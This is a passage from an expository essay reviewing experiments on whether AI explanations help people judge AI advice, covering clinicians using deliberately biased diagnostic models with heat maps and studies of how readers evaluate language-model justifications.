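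Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, comparing people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

These comparisons can give very different results for the same study. In the hotel review task, people scored 51.1 percent alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, a gain of 23.5 points. By Vaccaro's measure, this is a loss of 12.4 points, because the AI scored 87 percent alone. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an explanation, which would require a group that saw the same advice without one. Schemmer and colleagues made that comparison, so their meta-analysis is more direct evidence on explanations. Vaccaro's is more relevant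 to a hospital or bank deciding whether to involve a person at all.

#### A newer analysis and the role of feedback

Most participants in these experiments never learned which of their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that this made explanations look worse than they are. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis included groups that learned the correct answer after each case.

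Among results with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better than the better one alone, by about 0.30. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. Perhaps people can't tell what a good explanation looks like until they have seen which explanations came with wrong answers.

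The evidence for the benefit is weak. It comes from 24 results, and the likely values range from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. However, Berger and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for other differences between the studies one at a time.

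Two of the experiments with feedback also give reason for doubt. After each answer in the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues told participants whether they were right. The teams did beat both the person and the AI working alone, but they did equally well without explanations. In the experiment with persuasive reasons, participants learned the correct answer every time, and the explanations still didn't improve their decisions. An experiment that randomly gave some people explanations, some feedback, some both and some neither could settle the matter fairly cheaply.

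### Paid participants and planted mistakes

The participants were mostly novices rather than experienced loan officers. Most spent less than half an hour on an unfamiliar task, for a few dollars, and had good reason to finish quickly. That could make explanations look less useful than they would be to someone who had learned to read them.

Professionals don't necessarily check more, though. In the formula for checking, *b* is the value of a correct answer to the person who checks, not to the bank or the applicant. A wrong refusal may matter enormously to Bob but have no consequences for the loan officer. In several of the experiments, the online workers received a bonus when they got an answer right, which most reviewers don't.

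The AI's mistakes were artificial too. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so the AI was typically wrong in 15 to 35 percent of cases. Many systems in real use make far fewer mistakes, and people probably check less when one answer in a hundred is wrong than when one in five is. If so, the experiments understate how often people would accept a mistake from those systems. In the maze study, the AI was also simulated, and each wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, whereas real systems can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

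Some of the AI systems are now old. GPT-4o, which wrote the persuasive reasons, was no longer a leading model when Marusich and colleagues published their results. They compared its texts with those of newer models and expected similar effects on people, but they didn't test this.

These limits affect how large the effects are more than the basic pattern, which recurs across tasks involving beer reviews and used cars. Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, but they make people better at judging it mainly when they offer a quick way to find a mistake. How quickly someone can find one depends on what they already know. A doctor may see at a glance that a shadow on an X-ray doesn't support a diagnosis, which a crowd worker can't judge.

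## Clinicians diagnosing patients with a deliberately biased model

Doctors know which parts of a chest X-ray can show pneumonia, so they ought to notice when an AI system bases a pneumonia diagnosis on the bones. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used deliberately biased models to test whether clinicians can catch a faulty model by reviewing its logic.

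### Nine patients and a planted fault

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, each read vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three. The usual treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so a wrong diagnosis can easily lead to the wrong drug.

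All the clinicians began with two vignettes without AI. In the next six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model in three of these vignettes and from a biased one in the other three. According to The Hospitalist, the ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see heat maps as well.

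There were three biased models, each with a fault in one disease. A copy of the trial's registration, BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes them:

| Disease | Patients who always got a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Those aged 80 or older |
| Heart failure | Those with a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | Those whose X-ray the researchers had altered with a filter |

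Scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. Real models can pick up similar biases from hospital records. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on them could wrongly learn that women are at lower risk.

### What a heat map shows

The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a method for neural networks that process images. Such a network contains many small grids, called feature maps, which record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. One might respond to cloudy lung tissue and another to thin bone. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average effect on the disease score of slightly increasing the map's values. It then adds the weighted maps together:

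heat at position (*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and *w*ₖ is the map's weight. Negative totals become zero, so the colors mark only regions that raise the score.

In a sound pneumonia model, cloudy lung might have a weight of 0.9 and thin bone 0.1. If both patterns have a value of 2, the cloudy patch gets a heat of 1.8 and the thin bone 0.2. In a model that relies on signs of age, the weights might be reversed, and the heatmap would highlight the bones.

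The trial's biased pneumonia model was of this kind. The researchers had trained it to predict age, then presented its output as a pneumonia score. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The map was faithful in that it correctly showed that the score depended on the skeleton.

Even a faithful heat map shows only a location. A highlighted patch of lung could contain pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an old scar, and the map would look much the same, so a highlight in the right place is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A highlight in an irrelevant place should be more useful because it suggests that the score has no sound basis. The survey showed a heat map only when the score was above 50, when a biased model was most likely to mislead someone.

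### How accurate the clinicians were

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (interval 68.3 to 77.8) | | |
| Standard scores | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard scores with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased scores | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased scores with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

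The biased scores harmed clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard scores improved them. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as expected from models that gave too many high scores.

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect, slightly reduced accuracy, or prevented a good part of the errors the biased models caused. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI. The 1.5-point benefit with the standard model could also be due to chance.

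Everyone saw the vignettes without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have slightly affected the comparisons with that baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between heat maps and no heat maps, since both groups followed the same order.

Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and were surprised that clinicians still relied on the scores. But to benefit from seeing the spine highlighted, a clinician has to know that the colors mark what raised the score, realize that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that she should ignore the score altogether. Then she has to diagnose the patient again with the score still in her mind.

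She might also conclude that the model had found something in the bones that doctors don't know about. People often recommend medical AI because it detects patterns no doctor would look for, which makes a strange heat map easier to excuse. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

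The participants had a median age of 34 and were treating patients on a screen. Radiologists might read the maps better. Clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, but they would probably also have less time. An editorial published with the trial warned that time pressure could make such errors worse.

### Hiding the wrong scores

If clinicians can't tell which scores are wrong, a hospital could try hiding those scores. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. When the AI was wrong about a disease, some clinicians saw the wrong score and others saw a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the diseases where the system had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful.

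| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47 to 75) | 50% (36 to 65) | 55% (40 to 69) |
| Patients without the disease whom clinicians treated | 40% (18 to 67) | 55% (28 to 79) | 41% (19 to 68) |
| Patients with the disease whom clinicians didn't treat | 31% (22 to 42) | 41% (31 to 53) | 42% (31 to 53) |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. Perhaps they took a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. They may also have concentrated on the diseases whose scores they could see.

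The test conditions favored this approach because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong score, whereas a hospital would have to guess which scores were wrong.

### Do explanations inform or reassure?

Two critical articles appeared in 2021, before the first trial began. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that existing methods were unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased. They recommended testing models thoroughly, both where they were built and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations.

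Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that the growing consensus for explainable medical AI overstates its benefits and overlooks its drawbacks. An opaque model still makes the prediction when a post-hoc explanation is added. The explanation gives clinicians a false impression that they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

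The criticism is that explanations tell clinicians little but reassure them anyway. The trial supports the first claim fairly well, at least for heat maps. The map of the skeleton accurately showed what the model relied on and still didn't reliably help clinicians, so better fidelity alone would not have solved the problem.

The trial offers little support for the second claim. Clinicians who saw the heat maps made slightly fewer mistakes than those who didn't. If the heat maps had reassured them, they should have followed the biased scores more often and made more mistakes. But the trial's main measure was accuracy, so it can't show whether clinicians felt they understood the model.

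The evidence that explanations reassure clinicians is better for written explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained many errors.

Explanations can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. A doctor looking for a medical cause might dismiss the prediction after seeing that explanation, even though it was accurate and should have prompted her to call the family.

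#### The defense of interpretable models

Hatherley and colleagues largely agree with the critics about post-hoc explanations. In their example, a tool highlights the features of a breast scan that led a model to classify a patient as high risk. Even if the features are relevant, a doctor who disagrees with the model has little reason to change her mind.

They defend interpretable models instead. Like Buijsman, they argue that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much patients benefit, because specialists often reject good advice from systems they don't understand. For example, a doctor working alone might diagnose 75 percent of patients correctly. If she follows an opaque model with 90 percent accuracy for a random third of her patients, she reaches 80 percent. If she follows an interpretable model with 85 percent accuracy for a random four-fifths of her patients, she reaches 83 percent.

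Jabbour's first trial supports the general point that results depend on how clinicians respond to a model. But its participants trusted an opaque model too much, which is the opposite of the problem in this example, and making the model easier to trust would not have helped them. In the second trial, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This exploratory comparison suggests that clinicians with more training may rely on AI somewhat less.

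Neither trial tested an interpretable model. With such a model, doctors could have seen that it added many points for being over 80, which is clearer than a highlighted vertebra. A doctor might still have accepted this, because older people do get pneumonia more often. The people who overlooked the apartment with three bathrooms did so even though they could see exactly how their model worked.

In a later article, *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations, but warn that hospitals may have to accept lower accuracy. The remaining disagreement is over when interpretability is worth a loss of accuracy, and Jabbour's trials can't resolve it.

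Hatherley and colleagues also mention pathologists who want AI only to point out suspicious regions, which they then examine themselves. A heat map suits this purpose much better. The pathologist doesn't have to judge the model's reasoning, because she can decide from the tissue whether it is diseased. The map saves her some searching, as long as she doesn't neglect the areas it doesn't highlight.

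### Results from other clinicians

Some studies have been more favorable to explanations. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported on 76 dermatologists who judged skin lesions both with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on diseased cases and on healthy cases, was 79.9 percent with predictions alone (interval 77.0 to 82.6) and 82.7 percent with explanations (80.3 to 85.0). The improvement was statistically significant. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

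A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a less encouraging study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They read them without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with maps of the important regions as well. Taken together with Jabbour's first trial, the results are:

| Clinicians | No AI | AI prediction | Prediction with explanation |
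|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | Not compared here | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in every row, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, so explanations may sometimes help clinicians. But whether the AI was right mattered far more than whether it gave an explanation. The neurosurgeons may also have improved at the end because they had practiced. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

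*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so its favorable result can't show whether the explanations would have helped clinicians reject bad advice.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) included wrong advice in 6 of 24 recommendations on chest X-rays. As its title indicates, its results favored explanations that readers could check against the image. But every participant received wrong advice on the same X-rays, so if those images were harder to read, the study can't fully separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case.

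#### Advice from language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions before and after getting advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent (interval 67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6 percent (80.0 to 85.2), a much larger gain than in Jabbour's trial.

Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and 35.4 percent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. Both figures changed a lot when the model's advice came with a supporting citation.

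| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

Physicians appear to have treated a citation mainly as a reason to agree with the model. At these rates, citations improve physicians' answers overall only if the model is right in more than 57 percent of the cases where they disagree with it. However, the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the answers with citations may have differed in other ways, such as how convincing they were.

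According to *AI Consilium*, a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors using the AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

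#### Rare mistakes

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. In the first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with AI (interval 2.19 to 2.81). Pathologists changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6 percent of observations, and in 0.2 percent (12 observations) they had adopted the AI's mistake.

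This is good news for patients, but it doesn't show that pathologists are good at catching mistakes, because the AI may have been right in most of the roughly 5,300 observations. If it was wrong in 1 percent of them, the 12 mistakes the pathologists adopted were almost a quarter of all its mistakes. Jabbour's trial included many more mistakes than a good model would make, so it is better evidence of how clinicians handle bad advice than of how often bad advice will harm someone.

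#### Confidence and time

The pathology trial measured diagnostic confidence and time separately from accuracy. Other trials should do the same, because a doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis may cancel the test that would have corrected it.

In Jabbour's second trial, clinicians rated the difficulty of each case from 1 to 4. For cases with inaccurate predictions, the average was 1.17 without AI and 1.20 when they saw the wrong scores. Their accuracy fell by 12 points with the wrong scores, so they apparently had little sense that anything had gone wrong. They felt less sure of themselves when the system withheld its scores than when it showed wrong ones, and the average difficulty rating rose to 1.27.

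Even a real improvement in accuracy may take too much of a clinician's time. If heat maps raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, as they appeared to do with the standard model, they lead to one more correct assessment in about 67. A clinician who spends 20 seconds on each map would therefore spend about 22 minutes for each additional correct assessment. This might be well worth it for a dangerous disease, but a second opinion from a colleague could be a better use of the time.

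### What the doctor can tell the patient

Suppose Ruth, who is 84, comes to the hospital short of breath and her doctor prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia. Ruth can ask why the doctor thinks it's pneumonia, what else it could be, and what they will do if she doesn't improve. The doctor should be able to answer from Ruth's fever, blood tests and X-ray. She can't answer by citing a model's score of 92, or by pointing to a colored patch on the X-ray unless she can see something wrong there.

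Similarly, the citizens' jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match still expected a doctor to answer the patient's questions. Ruth could also ask whether the doctor used AI and how well it works for people her age. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, includes "Were patients like mine studied?" among seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool.

This question would be more useful to Ruth than a heat map. In a hypothetical test, a hospital runs the age-biased model on 1,000 patients. In each age group, 30 percent of patients have pneumonia. The model classifies 80 percent of younger patients correctly and labels everyone over 80 as having pneumonia.

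| | Under 80 | 80 or older | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With pneumonia, and flagged | 192 of 240 | 60 of 60 | 252 of 300 |
| Without pneumonia, but flagged | 112 of 560 | 140 of 140 | 252 of 700 |
| Correct predictions | 640 (80%) | 60 (30%) | 700 (70%) |
| Chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia | 63% | 30% | 50% |

A flag doesn't help the doctor diagnose Ruth, because 30 percent of patients her age have pneumonia whether or not the model flags them. The doctor can read this in a few seconds without knowing anything about neural networks. But the hospital has to report the right figures. If it reported only how many pneumonia cases the model caught, the model would look perfect for older patients.

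#### Where validation falls short

Someone has to think of sorting the patients by age, and few hospitals would think of sorting them by whether a filter had altered their X-ray, which caused the biased COPD model's errors. The groups also get smaller as they are matched more closely to a particular patient. The hospital may have records for 200 people over 80 but only four who also have Ruth's heart condition and take the same drugs, which is too few to conclude much from.

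The figures are also only as reliable as the records behind them. A dangerous model can pass a test, as happened with the asthma patients who survived pneumonia because of intensive care. Validation works much better for a question like the one in Jabbour's trials, which was whether a patient had a disease. In the second trial, several physicians had reviewed the charts to establish the answer.

A model may work less well outside the place where developers tested it. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90 percent accuracy on good photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred or badly lit, and the system often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses.

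Theunissen and Browning therefore want developers and hospitals to give clinicians an "institutional explanation". It would cover why the system is reliable for its task, who the developers tested it on, what they did to prevent bias, and who monitors it. For example, a dermatologist should know that a system trained mostly on light skin is probably less reliable on dark skin. This information helps with every patient, whereas clinicians have to interpret a heat map afresh each time.

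Reasons for a single output are still useful when a doctor can check them, for example to catch a smoking history in Ruth's file that isn't hers. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) argues that explanations matter more in poorer countries, where doctors often can't order another test or consult a specialist. The need is greater there, but those doctors also have fewer ways to find out that a plausible explanation is wrong.

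#### Who answers for the mistake

If Ruth has heart failure and the antibiotics delay her treatment, she or her family will probably question the doctor first. The doctor has to answer for ignoring clear signs of heart failure. A heat map could make the doctor's position worse, because a lawyer could ask why the doctor didn't notice the bones highlighted on her screen. Many of the clinicians in Jabbour's trial missed the same kind of warning.

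Babic and Cohen argue that post-hoc explanations can't support judgments of blame because they don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision. The biased pneumonia model suggests that an explanation can be a poor basis for blaming a doctor even when it does reveal what the score depended on, as this model's heat map did. Before holding a doctor responsible for missing a warning, a hospital should know whether doctors can generally recognize it.

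The hospital is also responsible for choosing the model and for testing it on patients like its own, since Ruth's doctor is unlikely to notice by herself that the model gives every patient over 80 a high score.

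## Exam answers and fact-checks from language models

Ruth's hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own patients before any doctor uses it. Nobody can do that for every question people ask a chatbot, so the person asking usually has to judge alone whether an answer is right. Chatbots help somewhat by giving reasons with almost every answer. These reasons support the answer but don't explain why the model produced it. Still, readers use them to decide whether to believe the answer, and researchers who study these reasons call them explanations.

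### Exam problems the reader can't solve

Readers depend most on an explanation when they can neither solve the problem nor look up the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreates this situation with maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Its 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow a solution but seldom find one themselves.

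Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a basic payment of $3. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- only the answer
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which is close to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
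- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that other model argued both for and against the answer

The last two columns of the table follow from the published acceptance rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Rejected wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
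| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 45.8% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 53.1% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 49.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 46.0% | 21.0 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted right answers much more often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation. People who saw the summary did slightly better than the answer-only group on both right and wrong answers. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations made people better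 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The criticism best fits the one-sided explanations, which led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. But these explanations increased acceptance of right answers by more.

#### What the tie hides

People judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation. Those who saw two-sided explanations caught 53 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 46 percent for those who saw the trace, but they also rejected more right answers.

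Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, half of them wrong. At these rates, a person reading traces accepts 27 wrong answers and rejects 12.5 right ones. With two-sided explanations, she accepts about 23.5 wrong answers and rejects about 16 right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer could lead to a dangerous dose of medicine and rejecting a right one only means asking a pharmacist.

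The trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If 90 of the 100 answers are right and people behave the same way, the two-sided explanation stops them from accepting less than one additional wrong answer but leads them to reject between six and seven additional right ones. People would probably become less suspicious of an AI that was usually right, but nobody has tested how that would change the comparison.

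The groups were also small, and each made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats each judgment as independent gives a range for the difference from 7 points in favor of the trace to 21 in favor of the two-sided explanation. The gap of about 15 points in discernment between the answer-only group and the best groups could also be due to chance. The experiment gives a reason to test two-sided explanations on many more people before preferring them.

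#### The explanations people liked best

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5 percent of the full traces. This is odd, because the one-sided explanations came from a different model, which could only guess how R1 had reached its answers. R1 wrote the traces itself while working toward those answers, though the traces may not be faithful.

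Whether people found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often in the second case (67 percent versus 56 percent). A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which users would lose if a company polished its traces to please them.

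*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). The one-sided explanations scored highest on a measure close to plausibility, but people caught the fewest wrong answers when using them.

### A score for whether readers can catch mistakes

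The share of correct judgments is a poor way to compare different models' explanations, because it depends heavily on how often each model is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called balanced verifiability that accounts for this.

A rater first judges each answer without seeing the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Then a rater judges each answer with the justification. The score is the average of the four groups' shares of correct judgments at this second stage:

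balanced verifiability = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted without the justification | 80 | 76 | *a* = 0.95 |
| Right, but rejected without it | 10 | 9 | *b* = 0.90 |
| Wrong, and rejected without it | 5 | 3 | *c* = 0.60 |
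| Wrong, but accepted without it | 5 | 1 | *d* = 0.20 |

The rater makes 89 correct judgments in 100 but has a balanced score of (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.66. A rater who accepted everything would make 90 correct judgments but score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect rater would score 1.

The balanced score, in percent, is 50 plus half the discernment. In the example, if easy and hard cases count equally, the rater accepts an average of 92.5 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, so the discernment is 32.5 points. Sorting the answers first prevents a justification from earning a high score merely because most of the answers were easy to judge without it.

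#### Why more accurate models scored lower

Zhu and colleagues calculated the score for seven language models on five sets of maths and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to score lower on all five, mainly because raters were worse at recognizing those models' wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through successive stages of training, first on example answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One model, Tulu 3.1, became 56 percentage points more accurate on grade-school arithmetic over the whole process, but the preference training made its mistakes harder to catch. Among wrong answers that the rater had accepted without a justification, the share that the rater judged correctly when shown one fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's justifications more fluent, including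 those for wrong answers, and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

Another possible reason is that a strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to catch them. Sorting the answers by whether the rater could judge them without help accounts for some of this, but probably not all. The strong models also made few mistakes to study. A model that answers 95 percent of 200 questions correctly makes only ten mistakes, which determine half its score.

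The stronger model can still be the better choice despite its lower score. As in the example of Uber's fraud software, a more accurate system can leave fewer mistakes uncorrected even if people catch a smaller share of them.

#### Changing the wording and changing the content

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Splitting a justification into numbered steps, simplifying it or making it more professional didn't reliably help, and all three lowered the score on the arithmetic questions. Making the models sound uncertain about their least confident answers hardly helped either, because their confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

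Two methods did raise the score. For maths, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same question and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This added 0.02 to 0.08 to the score, which makes sense because when two attempts at a calculation give different results, at least one must be wrong.

The comparison was unreliable for factual questions, where several attempts can repeat the same false belief. For these questions, a stronger model checked each factual claim in the justification and marked the ones it considered false, which added between 0.03 and 0.09. But anyone with a stronger model could ask it the question directly, so the result is less useful as a way to run a chatbot than as evidence that a justification needs information from outside the model that wrote it.

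Most of these results also depend on language models as raters. Zhu and colleagues compared the raters with 19 undergraduates who judged answers to competition maths problems. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students were correct 83.6 percent of the time without a justification and 80.9 percent with one, so the justifications didn't help people who could already do the maths. Language models that had to judge without first working through the problem improved from 55.0 to 84.8 percent with a justification.

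### Law school questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. The students chose their own answers, so the researchers counted an AI mistake as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one.

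| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations improved students' results both when its answer was right and when it was wrong, which persuasion alone can't do. Only students who saw these explanations did better than the AI by itself, which scored 60 percent. The probabilities were less useful, partly because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

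This conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations of law questions did no better than a confidence figure. The expert explanations came from that experiment. ChatGPT-5 is a much newer model, and its explanations may have been better. The questions also suit explanations because they contain everything a reader needs to check them. If the AI claims that a passage's author assumes something, the reader can check the passage. Someone who hasn't studied electromagnetism has nothing similar to check a physics solution against.

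In the same article, explanations helped much less with visual puzzles from a set called RAVEN, in which people infer a missing panel from a pattern of shapes. Among 100 students, those without AI solved 25 percent of the puzzles, and those given an AI's answer solved 54 to 61 percent, whatever else they saw. Students corrected only 16 percent of the AI's mistakes when they saw written explanations, compared with 38 percent when they saw probabilities, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

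In a smaller experiment, 27 students first tried puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. They solved 37.0 percent of the puzzles alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation as well. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their results.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. They also point out that the model, the explanations and the probabilities all differed between the two tasks, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

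The law school result is promising, but it rests on 20 students per group and only four questions that the AI got wrong. An obvious slip in the AI's explanation for just one of those four could have raised the share of corrected mistakes by up to 25 percentage points. Repeating the study with many more questions would show whether the AI's explanations usually expose its mistakes.

### Contradictions and links in factual answers

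People could look up the answers to many of the questions they ask chatbots. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An imaginary chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

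| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

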